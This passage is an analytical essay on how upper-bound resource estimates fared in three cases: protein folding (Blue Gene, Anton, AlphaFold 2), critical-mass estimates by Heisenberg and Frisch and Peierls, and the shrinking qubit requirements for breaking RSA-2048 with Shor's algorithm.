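IBM announced such a computer in December 1999. Its press release, reproduced in *Blue Matter* (Germain, 2005), promised a $100 million project called Blue Gene to build a machine 500 times as fast as any then running and 1,000 times as fast as Deep Blue. *IBM gears up to gene challenge* (Crease, 2003) reports that IBM meant to finish it by 2005. According to C2 Wiki's *Blue Gene*, the finished machine would take about a year to fold a protein of 300 amino acids, calculating over a billion forces at each of a trillion steps.

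The one-year estimate was optimistic by IBM's own arithmetic. A trillion steps at 1,000 instructions per force come to 10^24 instructions, which would take a petaflop machine about thirty years. To finish in one year, the machine would have to calculate each force in about 30 operations.

### Why faster computers were not enough

The first machine in the series, Blue Gene/L, had a peak speed of about a fifth of a petaflop in 2005. By October of that year, Germain's group at IBM had completed two simulations of a microsecond each. In a test on a protein called rhodopsin, with 43,000 atoms spread over 16,384 processing nodes, each step took 3.1 thousandths of a second. A day of computing simulated 55 nanoseconds, and at that rate a full millisecond would have taken about fifty years.

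More processors would hardly have helped. Going from 4,096 nodes to 16,384 shortened each step by only about a fifth, because each node already handled fewer than three atoms and the nodes had to keep exchanging data. Each step also depends on the one before it, so the steps can't run in parallel. D. E. Shaw Research (2008), a private laboratory in New York, put the longest useful run at about a month. To fit 10^12 steps into a month, each step can take an average of 2.6 microseconds at most.

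Meiron and colleagues had a more basic objection. The forces come from a formula, called a force field, whose constants researchers fit to experiments and to quantum calculations on smaller systems. A force field that they had calibrated on proteins made mostly of helices often needed changes for proteins made mostly of flat sheets. With a bad force field, a faster computer would only reach the wrong shape sooner. (Brain simulations have a similar problem with the unmeasured strengths of synapses.)

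The objection was fair. Researchers trying to fold a small protein called FiP35 used more than three months of supercomputer time to simulate 10 microseconds, and the chain didn't reach its natural shape. Later work traced the failure to the force field.

### Anton

D. E. Shaw Research reduced the time per step by building a computer for this one calculation. Anton, which began running in October 2008, had 512 specialised chips, with circuits that did little except calculate forces between pairs of particles. Shaw, Dror and colleagues report in *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* that a step took about 15 microseconds, compared with 88.5 milliseconds on a single core of an ordinary processor. Anton could simulate more than 15 microseconds of molecular motion a day, so simulating a millisecond took about two months.

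The laboratory soon completed a simulation of just over a millisecond, a hundred times as long as the previous record. The protein was already folded when the run began, although people sometimes describe it as the first millisecond of folding. Shaw (2010) explains in *Atomic level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins* that the run showed how the folded protein shifts among a few distinct shapes.

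The simulations that showed folding were shorter. With an improved force field, FiP35 went from a fully stretched chain to its natural shape in 38 microseconds, with an error of about one ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre. In two longer runs at a higher temperature, it folded or unfolded 15 times. The average folding time was 10 microseconds, close to the 14 measured in the laboratory.

The next year, *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen 2011) reported simulations of twelve proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids, all using the same force field. Eleven of the original twelve folded to the right shape. The last was unstable in the simulation, so the team replaced it with a related protein that did fold. The simulations covered a total of about 8 milliseconds and included more than 400 foldings and unfoldings. For eight proteins, the typical folded shape was within 2 ångströms of the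 experimental one.

These results are good evidence that the construction works for small proteins. But the team picked proteins that fold unusually fast, and an ordinary protein of 300 amino acids may fold much more slowly. If it took a second, Anton would need about 180 years to simulate it folding once.

### AlphaFold 2

John Jumper, one of Shaw's co-authors on the 2010 paper, later led the work on AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Its neural network takes the protein's sequence, along with the sequences of related proteins from other organisms, and outputs the position of every atom except the hydrogens, without simulating how the protein folds.

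DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet made public. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best team's was 2.8. Nearly two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions were about as good as experimental structures, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*.

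Jumper and colleagues trained the network on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about a week and then four more days. Each core has a peak speed of about 6×10^13 FLOP per second, so eleven days at full speed would be about 7×10^21 FLOP. Training runs typically reach about 40% of peak speed, which gives about 3×10^21 FLOP.

IBM's count is a poor basis for comparison because it includes every pair of atoms. Modern programs calculate the forces between close neighbours directly and approximate the rest on a grid. Meiron and colleagues doubted that such methods would save much at this size, but the timings for ordinary processors imply otherwise. A core that performs at most 2×10^10 FLOP per second and takes 88.5 milliseconds per step uses at most 2×10^9 FLOP per step, about 500 times less than IBM assumed.

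| Computation | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|
| Simulating 1 millisecond of folding, all pairs of atoms | 10^24 |
| Simulating 1 millisecond of folding, efficient method | 2×10^21 |
| Simulating 1 second of folding, efficient method | 2×10^24 |
| Training one AlphaFold 2 network | 3×10^21 |
| Predicting one protein of 384 amino acids with AlphaFold 2 | At most 10^16 |

Training AlphaFold 2 took about as much computation as an efficient simulation of one protein that folds in a millisecond. DeepMind trained five final networks, plus an earlier one that generated extra training examples, so the total was perhaps 2×10^22 FLOP, excluding failed experiments. That is still about a hundredth of the computation needed to simulate a protein that folds in a second.

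The large saving in computing time comes after training, because the same network can predict one protein after another. A protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor. Humans have about 20,000 kinds of protein, and if they were all that long, a single processor could predict them all in two weeks. Anton would need over 3,600 years to simulate them all folding, even if each took only a millisecond to fold.

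### What the shortcut needed

The FLOP comparison leaves out most of what made AlphaFold 2 possible. Jumper and colleagues trained it on structures that experimenters had deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, by April 2018. If each of the 100,000 known structures took half a person-year to determine, the collection took 50,000 person-years. A simulation also needs experimental data, to fit its force field, but far less.

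The network also needs related sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, even when they are far apart on the chain. Someone who compares the same protein across many species can therefore guess which parts touch. *Starting at Go* describes how researchers turned to such statistical clues around 2010, when it had become evident that physics alone would not reach atomic accuracy without some revolutionary advance. (Anton's results suggest that this was too pessimistic for very small proteins.)

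One of the databases that AlphaFold 2 searches covers 2.2 billion protein sequences, many from soil and seawater. AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than 100 helps little. A protein with no known relatives is therefore a hard case for the network, though not for a simulation.

### What simulation is still for

*Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* (2025) reports that AlphaFold 2's predictions covered the proteins of 48 organisms and most of those in Swiss-Prot, a curated database. In 2024 Jumper and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, received a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

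AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which is usually a single static snapshot. The network refines its prediction over many steps, but these are not the stages a real chain passes through as it folds. Biologists who want to know how a protein folds, or how it moves when a drug binds to it, still use simulations.

Lindorff-Larsen's simulations showed the order in which the parts of each protein come together. The team could compare the folding paths of eleven of the twelve proteins. Nine followed essentially one route every time, and the other two each had two distinct routes. Meiron and colleagues had noted in 2005 that someone can predict the final shape without considering how the protein folds, but that the path matters in diseases where misfolded proteins clump together.

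Neural networks have since taken over part of this work too. BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, generates a sample of the different shapes a protein adopts. Its training data included more than 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular dynamics, so this shortcut was learned partly from simulation. BioEmu doesn't show how long a protein takes to change from one shape to another, or what path it follows.

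### How the bound did

The bound held as a limit on computation. Predicting the shape of an ordinary protein needed far less than IBM's 10^24 operations, even counting all of AlphaFold 2's training. But it was always a soft upper bound, because the largest protein in the 2011 study had 80 amino acids, and a force field that works at that size could fail at 300.

IBM's schedule implied a folded protein of ordinary size by about 2006, but accurate prediction came in 2020. The date was too early, which is the error an upper bound is supposed to rule out. In IBM's defence, the project was mainly about how proteins fold, and a year-long run for one protein would not have given biologists a practical way to find proteins' shapes.

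A forecast based on Anton's measured speed in 2008 would have been better grounded, but its date would not have been much more useful. If such machines doubled in speed every two years and a laboratory was willing to wait a month for each run, it could have simulated proteins that fold in a millisecond in about 2010 and those that take a second in about 2030. These dates are twenty years apart, and each is for simulating one protein folding once, whereas biologists wanted the shapes of many thousands.

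The growth of the databases and the progress of neural networks determined when the breakthrough came, and an estimate of the computation needed for the simulation includes neither. In 2005, Meiron and colleagues came closer to the eventual route. They expected no breakthrough from a bigger machine but thought one might come from better algorithms or new ideas if many researchers tried many approaches, though they didn't say when.

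## The atomic bomb: when a sufficient amount was taken for the amount required

Physicists who wondered in 1939 whether anyone could build an atomic bomb had to ask how much of an expensive resource it would take, much as IBM's planners did. The resource was uranium-235, a rare form of uranium whose nuclei split easily when a neutron hits them. Each split, or fission, releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and about 1% heavier, so separating the two takes a great many small steps.

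A rich country at war might produce a few dozen kilograms of enriched uranium, but not tons. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, report that the American separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion. The plants had produced about 70 kilograms by mid-August 1945, enough for one bomb, and produced another 165 by the end of the year. Even at the faster rate of those last months, ten tons would have taken more than twenty years.

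### Heisenberg's explanation at Farm Hall

Werner Heisenberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for helping create quantum mechanics, was the leading theorist in Germany's wartime uranium project. After Germany's defeat, the Allies held him and nine colleagues at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, where British intelligence secretly recorded their conversations. On 6 August 1945 the prisoners heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first thought the Americans were bluffing. He said he could believe that they had ten tons of enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235.

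This puzzled Otto Hahn, the chemist who had helped discover fission, because Heisenberg used to tell him that a bomb would take 50 kilograms. Late that evening Hahn asked how the bomb worked. Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, print Heisenberg's answer and fill in the arithmetic he skipped:

1. In pure uranium-235, every neutron produces two more, so the number doubles with each generation.
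2. After 80 generations there are 2^80, or about 10^24, neutrons. That is roughly the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium.
3. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres before it causes a fission, and the new neutrons fly off in random directions.
4. The distance covered by a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 80 generations end up, typically, at a distance of

$$6\ \text{cm} \times \sqrt{80} \approx 54\ \text{cm}$$

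Heisenberg concluded that he needed a lump of uranium-235 with a radius of 54 centimetres, which he said would weigh about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that it would weigh about 13 tons, more than any bomber of the Second World War could carry.

### Why a much smaller lump is enough

Heisenberg's sphere is so large that most of the neutrons would still be inside it after 80 generations. It would certainly explode. But a chain reaction can lose many of its neutrons and still grow. If each fission releases ν neutrons, and each of them has a probability P of causing another fission before it escapes, the reaction grows whenever

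$$\nu P > 1$$

With 2.3 neutrons per fission, P only has to exceed 0.43, so more than half the neutrons can escape. Losses do slow the growth. If 1.5 neutrons from each fission go on to cause another, instead of two, reaching 10^24 takes about 136 generations instead of 80. But a generation lasts only about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the extra ones add about half a microsecond. (The hot uranium also expands, which stops the reaction, so a practical bomb needs more than the bare minimum.)

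In a 2001 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Bernstein explained the mistake in terms of the equation Heisenberg should have used. One term describes neutrons leaking out through the surface, and another, which Heisenberg had in effect left out, describes new neutrons appearing inside.

The critical mass is the smallest amount of uranium that keeps a chain reaction going. Bernstein and Cassidy say that a sphere of this mass has a radius very roughly equal to the distance a neutron travels between fissions. Heisenberg put that distance at 6 centimetres, which gives a sphere of about 17 kilograms. (Bernstein and Cassidy give one kilogram, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) Heisenberg's sphere was about nine times as wide (√80), and since weight grows with the cube of the radius, it was about 700 times as heavy. *Getting even with Heisenberg* (Landsman 2002) puts the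 correct value at 15 to 60 kilograms, depending on whether the uranium has a tamper, a heavy casing that reflects neutrons back into it.

Heisenberg found his mistake within days. On 14 August he gave the other prisoners a lecture in which he balanced the neutrons being produced against those escaping. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present to the German Military* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) gives his result as a critical radius of 6.2 centimetres, which corresponds to about 19 kilograms.

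### The memorandum of March 1940

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had done a calculation of this kind more than five years earlier. At the time, there seemed to be good arguments that a bomb would not work. In ordinary uranium, the uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to continue. Some physicists hoped to solve this by slowing the neutrons with water, but slow neutrons take about a ten-thousandth of a second to hit another nucleus. By then the uranium would have blown itself apart with no more force than an ordinary explosive.

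None of this applied to pure uranium-235, in which fast neutrons can sustain a chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* describes how Frisch asked Peierls in about February 1940 what would happen if someone had a large piece of uranium-235. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass the previous autumn but had not put numbers into it, because the necessary quantities were only roughly known.

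In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, the two men guessed the numbers. They assumed that almost every collision with a neutron would split the nucleus, so a neutron would travel only 2.6 centimetres between fissions. With 2.3 neutrons per fission, neutrons are produced as fast as they escape when the radius of the sphere is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. Such a sphere weighs 600 grams, and they suggested about a kilogram for a bomb.

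They also estimated how much energy the bomb would release before it expanded too far:

$$E = 0.2\,M\,\frac{r^2}{\tau^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{r}{r_0}}-1\right)$$

M is the mass, r the radius, r₀ the critical radius, and τ the time in which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of about 2.7. The formula gives no energy at the critical radius. At twice that radius, where the sphere weighs 4.7 kilograms, it gives energy equivalent to several thousand tons of dynamite, about a tenth of all the energy that fission could release.

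The figure of 600 grams was 25 to 100 times too low. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, traces the error to Frisch and Peierls's guess about how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless calls their analysis "fundamentally sound". One way to check this is to redo both arguments with the correct distance between fissions, about 17 centimetres according to Bernstein and Cassidy.

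| Argument | Distance between fissions | Radius | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg's random walk | 6 cm (his figure) | 54 cm | 13 tons |
| Heisenberg's random walk | 17 cm (correct) | 152 cm | 280 tons |
| Frisch and Peierls's balance | 2.6 cm (their figure) | 2.1 cm | 0.6 kg |
| Frisch and Peierls's balance | 17 cm (correct) | 13.6 cm | 200 kg |

With the correct distance, Frisch and Peierls's method gives an answer within about a factor of three of the top of Landsman's range. The answer is now too high because they ignored neutrons that bounce off nuclei without splitting them and so spend longer inside the sphere. Correcting the distance makes Heisenberg's first answer twenty times worse.

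Their mistake made the bomb look far easier to build than it was. Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of nearly pure uranium-235 a day, enough for one of their bombs every ten days. At that rate, the 70 kilograms that Oak Ridge had produced by mid-August 1945 would have taken nearly two years. The tubes also turned out to be a poor method. The Americans built a plant of this type, but they designed it only to raise the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to 0.86%.

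Even so, the memorandum led the British government to take the idea seriously. The Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995* credits it with a role in setting up the MAUD Committee, which studied whether a bomb was possible, and later the British and American bomb projects. By the summer of 1941, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the committee had raised the estimated critical mass to ten kilograms and expected a bomb in about two years, but it took four.

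### What Heisenberg believed during the war

Historians disagree about whether Heisenberg first made his mistake at Farm Hall or had been making it since 1940. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued in a 1998 book, which Landsman reviews, that Heisenberg believed the mistaken figure in tons throughout the war. Rose thought this belief stopped Heisenberg from recommending an all-out effort, and that this was the true reason Germany never got a bomb.

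The recollections of Charles Frank, a wartime adviser to British intelligence, support Rose's case. In a letter published in 1988, Frank recalled that Heisenberg had opened his Farm Hall lecture with the random walk and called it the way "they had worked it out before". Frank also thought Heisenberg had said that he gave this estimate at a German meeting in 1940. But Frank was recalling events from decades earlier, and he hedged most of his account with "I think".

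Several pieces of evidence suggest a much smaller figure. Besides Hahn's recollection of 50 kilograms, a German army report from February 1942 mentions a critical mass of 10 to 100 kilograms. In June 1942 Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked Heisenberg how large a bomb would have to be to destroy a city, and Heisenberg later recalled answering that its active part would be about the size of a pineapple. A uranium sphere of roughly that size, with a radius of 7 centimetres, weighs about 27 kilograms. The physicist Manfred von Ardenne also remembered Heisenberg and Hahn telling him that a few kilograms would be enough.

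In *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, Logan (1999) objects that the figure in the army report appears only in a parenthetical remark about plutonium, an artificial element that can also fuel a bomb. He reads the main text as describing an unworkable bomb made from a reactor weighing many tons. Landsman thinks the small figure probably refers to plutonium, but points out that plutonium's critical mass is about a third of uranium-235's. Anyone who had correctly calculated that kilograms of plutonium would be enough should have doubted that uranium needed tons.

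Meyer and Schwarz believe that Heisenberg knew the right order of magnitude. They suggest that he used the random walk at Farm Hall because it was simple to explain to a chemist, and spoke of tons because he thought somebody might be listening. This is hard to accept, because a month earlier he had laughed at the idea that the British had installed microphones, and on the night of the Hiroshima news he told Hahn that he had "never worked it out". The correct explanation is also no harder for a chemist to follow.

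Their analysis of Heisenberg's first wartime report is more useful. In December 1939 he had derived a formula for the number of neutrons that escape from a uranium sphere for each one that a source puts in:

$$\frac{n'}{n} = \frac{1}{\cos(R/l)}$$

Here R is the radius and l is a length that depends on how neutrons spread and multiply in the material. The ratio becomes infinite when R reaches πl/2, which is the critical radius. Heisenberg was studying reactors and didn't apply the formula to a bomb. He had most of the mathematics for finding the critical mass, but nobody had yet measured the quantities it required for pure uranium-235.

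The evidence fits best if Heisenberg had smaller figures in mind at various times but had never done a calculation he trusted. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the American bomb, similarly argues in *The German Uranium Project* (2000) that Heisenberg's failure to calculate the critical mass in August 1945 indicates he had not worked on a bomb during the war.

### Whether a better figure would have changed German policy

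Landsman accepts that Heisenberg didn't understand how to design a bomb but thinks Rose vastly overestimates the importance of the critical mass. The Allies had unconditional government support, almost unlimited industry and an extraordinary concentration of scientists, none of which Germany had, and they still finished the bomb only after the war in Europe had ended. In December 1941 the German army wanted research that would have military use within nine months, and the physicists said a bomb would take much longer.

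Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, also attributes the decision to the enormous industrial cost. He worked under Heisenberg after the war and defends him, so his account of Heisenberg's motives needs some caution, but the Farm Hall recordings support him on scale. In them, Heisenberg said that the physicists would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men.

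Popp and colleagues tested the argument about cost by comparing the American project with Germany's V-2 rocket programme, which cost two billion marks. Oak Ridge cost about one and a half times as much at the 1940 exchange rate, and Germany's economy was less than half the size of America's. They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. Their argument is persuasive because Oak Ridge's costs were for a bomb with the true critical mass. If Germany couldn't afford 50 kilograms of uranium-235, Heisenberg's belief that a bomb needed tons can't have prevented a uranium bomb.

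A correct calculation might have mattered more for plutonium. Popp and colleagues think Germany had a small chance of making a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a large, well-organized project by about mid-1940. In their view, German scientists never understood the bomb as well as Frisch and Peierls did in March 1940, and nobody in the government asked them for an analysis that could have supported a decision. Frisch and Peierls apparently wrote their memorandum in a few days. But even with a memorandum of the same quality, the German government would still have had to be willing to spend billions of marks on a bomb while its army was winning without one.

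### Why the mistake could last

Heisenberg's 13 tons was correct as an upper bound, but he was wrong to say that he "must have" that much. Someone who mistakes a sufficient amount for the required amount will conclude that a bomb is generations away, much as people sometimes use the evolution anchor to argue that AI is distant.

A figure that is too high can also discourage people from checking it. Heisenberg told Hahn that he had never done the calculation because he never believed anyone could get pure uranium-235. Anyone who thought separation was impossible had no reason to work out how much a bomb needed, and anyone who thought a bomb needed tons had little reason to work on separation. Frisch and Peierls's figure was far too low, but it made a bomb look feasible, so the British kept studying the problem and raised the estimate more than tenfold in little over a year. Heisenberg corrected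 his own figure within about a week of learning that somebody had built the bomb.

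## Breaking RSA encryption: a bound that has been lowered again and again

Heisenberg confused the amount that is enough with the amount that is necessary, and cryptographers have to keep the two apart. RSA is an encryption method that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977. Each user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who factors that number can read the user's messages. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so RSA is secure only while every available method needs too many computing resources to be practical. Any published attack whose resource requirements are known therefore sets an upper bound on the resources needed to break RSA.

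### The 129-digit challenge

In 1977 Martin Gardner challenged readers of his *Scientific American* column to decode a message by factoring a 129-digit number. He reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a slightly smaller number, of 125 or 126 digits, would take the fastest computers of the day about 40 quadrillion years with the best algorithm known (quoted in *1 TB Encryption Key?*, 2018). The 129-digit number was factored 17 years later, in 1994, after about 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries completed the main part of the calculation in eight months.

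The volunteers used a method called the quadratic sieve, which dates from the early 1980s. It looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target, because the difference between two such numbers often shares a factor with the target. Finding a pair takes millions of partial results, which computers can collect independently, so strangers could help by email.

The search would have taken a machine running a million instructions a second about 5,000 years. A Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1977, would have needed about 60 years with the 1994 algorithm. Better algorithms therefore account for nearly all of the gap between the estimate and the result. They contributed a factor of about 6×10^14, while machines and volunteers together contributed a factor of about 90. The average volunteer supplied only a sixth of a Cray-1's speed and would have needed 400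 years alone. Faster chips helped mainly by making computers of that speed cheap enough for hundreds of people to have one.

Much of the gap closed almost immediately. The 1978 paper in which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described RSA included a formula for the number of steps needed by the fastest factoring method they knew. For a 129-digit number, the formula implies about 19,000 years at a million steps a second. The figure of 40 quadrillion years was correct as an upper bound, but anyone who relied on it to judge how safe RSA was assumed that nobody would find a better algorithm.

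Later records show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In 2019 a team factored a 240-digit number and also set a record for discrete logarithms, a related problem that other encryption methods rely on. The team reran its discrete-logarithm software on the same kind of machines that had set the previous record. According to a passage quoted in *RSA-240 Factored* (Schneier, 2019), the main stage of the new, larger problem would have taken 25% less time on those machines than the main stage of the old problem had, so faster hardware can't explain the improvement.

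Common RSA keys now have 2,048 bits, or 617 digits. The threat to them comes from quantum computers, since no published method for ordinary computers comes close to factoring a number that long.

### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, describe the method, which has three steps:

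1. Pick a random number g and take the remainders of g, g², g³ and so on after division by N, the number to factor. They repeat with some period r.
2. Find r.
3. If r is even, then N divides

$$g^r-1=(g^{r/2}-1)(g^{r/2}+1)$$

If N divides neither bracket, each bracket shares a factor with N, and an ordinary computer can find that factor almost instantly.

If N = 15 and g = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so r is 4. The remainder of 7² is 4, so the two brackets give 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

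Ordinary computers can't complete the second step for a large key because the period is too long. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. It can therefore calculate the remainders for a combination of all the exponents at once, and interference between them reveals the period. A random g works at least half the time.

The attack on RSA is a full upper-bound construction, since every step is known and only the machine to run it is missing. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets out the attack on a 2,048-bit key in a language for computer-checked proofs. Each attempt may fail up to half the time, so the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is at least 7/8. But a proof about ideal qubits doesn't show that anyone can build a machine with reliable ones.

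Real qubits make mistakes. The usual assumption is one error per thousand operations, and factoring a 2,048-bit key takes billions of operations. Engineers plan to spread each logical qubit, the kind the algorithm uses, over many physical ones, so that they can detect errors and correct them. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a simple version of the calculation:

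$$4{,}096\ \text{logical} \times 729\ \text{physical per logical} \approx 3\ \text{million physical qubits}$$

### From a billion qubits to under a million

More careful estimates also count the space and time the calculation needs. The ones Gidney and Ekerå collected, which date from 2009 to 2019, range from 6.5 billion physical qubits down to 170 million. A typical early estimate, by Austin Fowler and colleagues in 2012, was a billion.

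Gidney and Ekerå brought the number down to 20 million. Nearly all the work in Shor's algorithm is multiplication, and they used small tables of precomputed results to merge several multiplications into one. Together with other savings, this cut the number of Toffoli gates by more than a factor of ten. (A Toffoli gate is a basic three-qubit operation, and error correction makes it especially expensive.)

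Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, kept the same hardware assumptions and lowered the estimate to 897,864 physical qubits. Researchers had widely assumed that arithmetic on a 2,048-bit number needed at least 2,048 logical qubits. In 2024, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher avoided this requirement by working with remainders modulo many small primes and keeping only the leading part of the answer. Their method needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which Gidney reduced to 6.5 billion. His version uses about 1,400 logical qubits, compared with about 6,200 in 2019.

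Gidney also stored idle logical qubits more densely, using 430 physical qubits for each instead of 1,352. This saves about 1.2 million physical qubits across the 1,280 idle logical qubits. Without this saving, his machine would need about 2.1 million, so most of the fall from 20 million came from the new arithmetic and from using fewer and smaller "factories", the areas of the machine that prepare special states for Toffoli gates.

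Gidney's design needs fewer qubits partly because it runs for longer. It uses about 4.5 million qubit-days (qubits multiplied by days), compared with 5.9 million for the 2019 design. But even the smallest 2019 design needed 16 million qubits for a six-day run, so a small, slow machine had not been an option before.

### The estimates of 2026

Gidney saw no way to lower his estimate by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. The lowest estimates of 2026 use different hardware assumptions.

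*The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) describes a machine that would need fewer than 100,000 qubits to break RSA in a month, or 139,000 to do it in a week. It uses error-correcting codes that protect many logical qubits in one block. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that these codes lack efficient decoders and require each qubit to be linked to ten others, in a pattern that doesn't fit on a flat chip. A smaller machine of this kind could therefore be harder to build than a larger one with simple connections.

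*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives an estimate of about 23,000 qubits. Ordinary qubits have two kinds of error, bit-flips and phase-flips. Cat qubits are designed to make bit-flips very rare, and the estimate assumes that none occur, so only phase-flips need to be corrected.

Researchers also improved the calculation for Gidney's original type of hardware. In November, *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) cut the run time on a million qubits to 2.66 days. The same month, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to search for circuits that need fewer resources, so AI is now helping to lower the bound.

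| Estimate | Physical qubits | Assumed error rate | Running time | Main source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | 1 billion | 0.1% | 1.1 days | Early baseline |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 0.1% | 8 hours | Tables that merge multiplications |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | 0.1% | Under a week | Arithmetic on small remainders |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 month | Codes that protect many qubits together |
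| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 23,000 | 0.05% phase-flips, no bit-flips | 3.14 days | Qubits with only one kind of error |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | 1 million | 0.1% | 2.66 days | Shared table lookups |

The first three rows describe similar machines, and the requirement falls a thousandfold across them. The drop to 23,000 is less impressive because it depends on better hardware as well as better methods.

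All these figures may be too low for today's qubits. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) finds that, at the error rates measured on superconducting machines, the median requirement is about 4.6 times the conventional estimate, with a 90% interval spanning a factor of about forty. The conventional estimates are soft upper bounds that hold only if hardware reaches the assumed quality.

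### When the two lines cross

Quantum computers are still far too small to break RSA. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) reports that experimenters have computed with arrays of hundreds of atoms and trapped more than 6,000. Trapping atoms is much easier than running billions of reliable operations on them, so trapping more than 6,000 does not mean that experimenters are close to building the 10,000-qubit computer in the title. The estimate of 23,000 is also hard to compare with these arrays because it is for cat qubits rather than atoms.

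The date when someone can break a key depends on how fast machines grow and how fast the requirement falls. If the best machine has M qubits and an attack needs R, the wait in years is

$$t=\frac{\log_{10}(R/M)}{\log_{10}g+\log_{10}f}$$

where g is the yearly growth in machine size and f is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) puts the requirement at about 10^9 in 2010 and 10^6 in 2025, a fall of about 1.6-fold a year.

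Suppose a machine has 1,000 qubits of the necessary quality, an attack needs a million, and machines double in size every two years. The wait is 20 years if the requirement stays fixed, but under nine if it keeps falling at the past rate. Better methods therefore matter as much here as algorithmic progress does in AI. They also arrive irregularly, and someone tracking only the hardware would not expect them. A paper that cut the requirement tenfold tomorrow would shorten the second wait by almost three years.

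### Setting deadlines before the machine exists

Governments can't wait until a quantum computer can break RSA before they replace it, because an adversary can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. If a ministry must keep its files secret for 15 years and needs five years to replace its encryption, it has to begin 20 years before such a computer exists.

In November 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, proposed deprecating the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035 (Regenscheid, 2026). Gidney agreed with these dates. He didn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but wrote, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". NIST's final report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), came out in October 2026. It kept 2035 as the final date, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable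 Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

An executive order of June 2026 had already set earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that these systems must switch to quantum-resistant methods of exchanging keys by 2030 and of signing documents by 2031. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) directs agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030 and to submit a plan within 120 days.

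Companies have started adopting the new standards before these deadlines. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare now uses one of them, ML-KEM, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). ML-KEM usually runs alongside an older method, so an attacker would have to break both.

### The lattice results of November 2026

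ML-KEM relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal version of its Claude model had found. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which ML-KEM and another standard, ML-DSA, both use.

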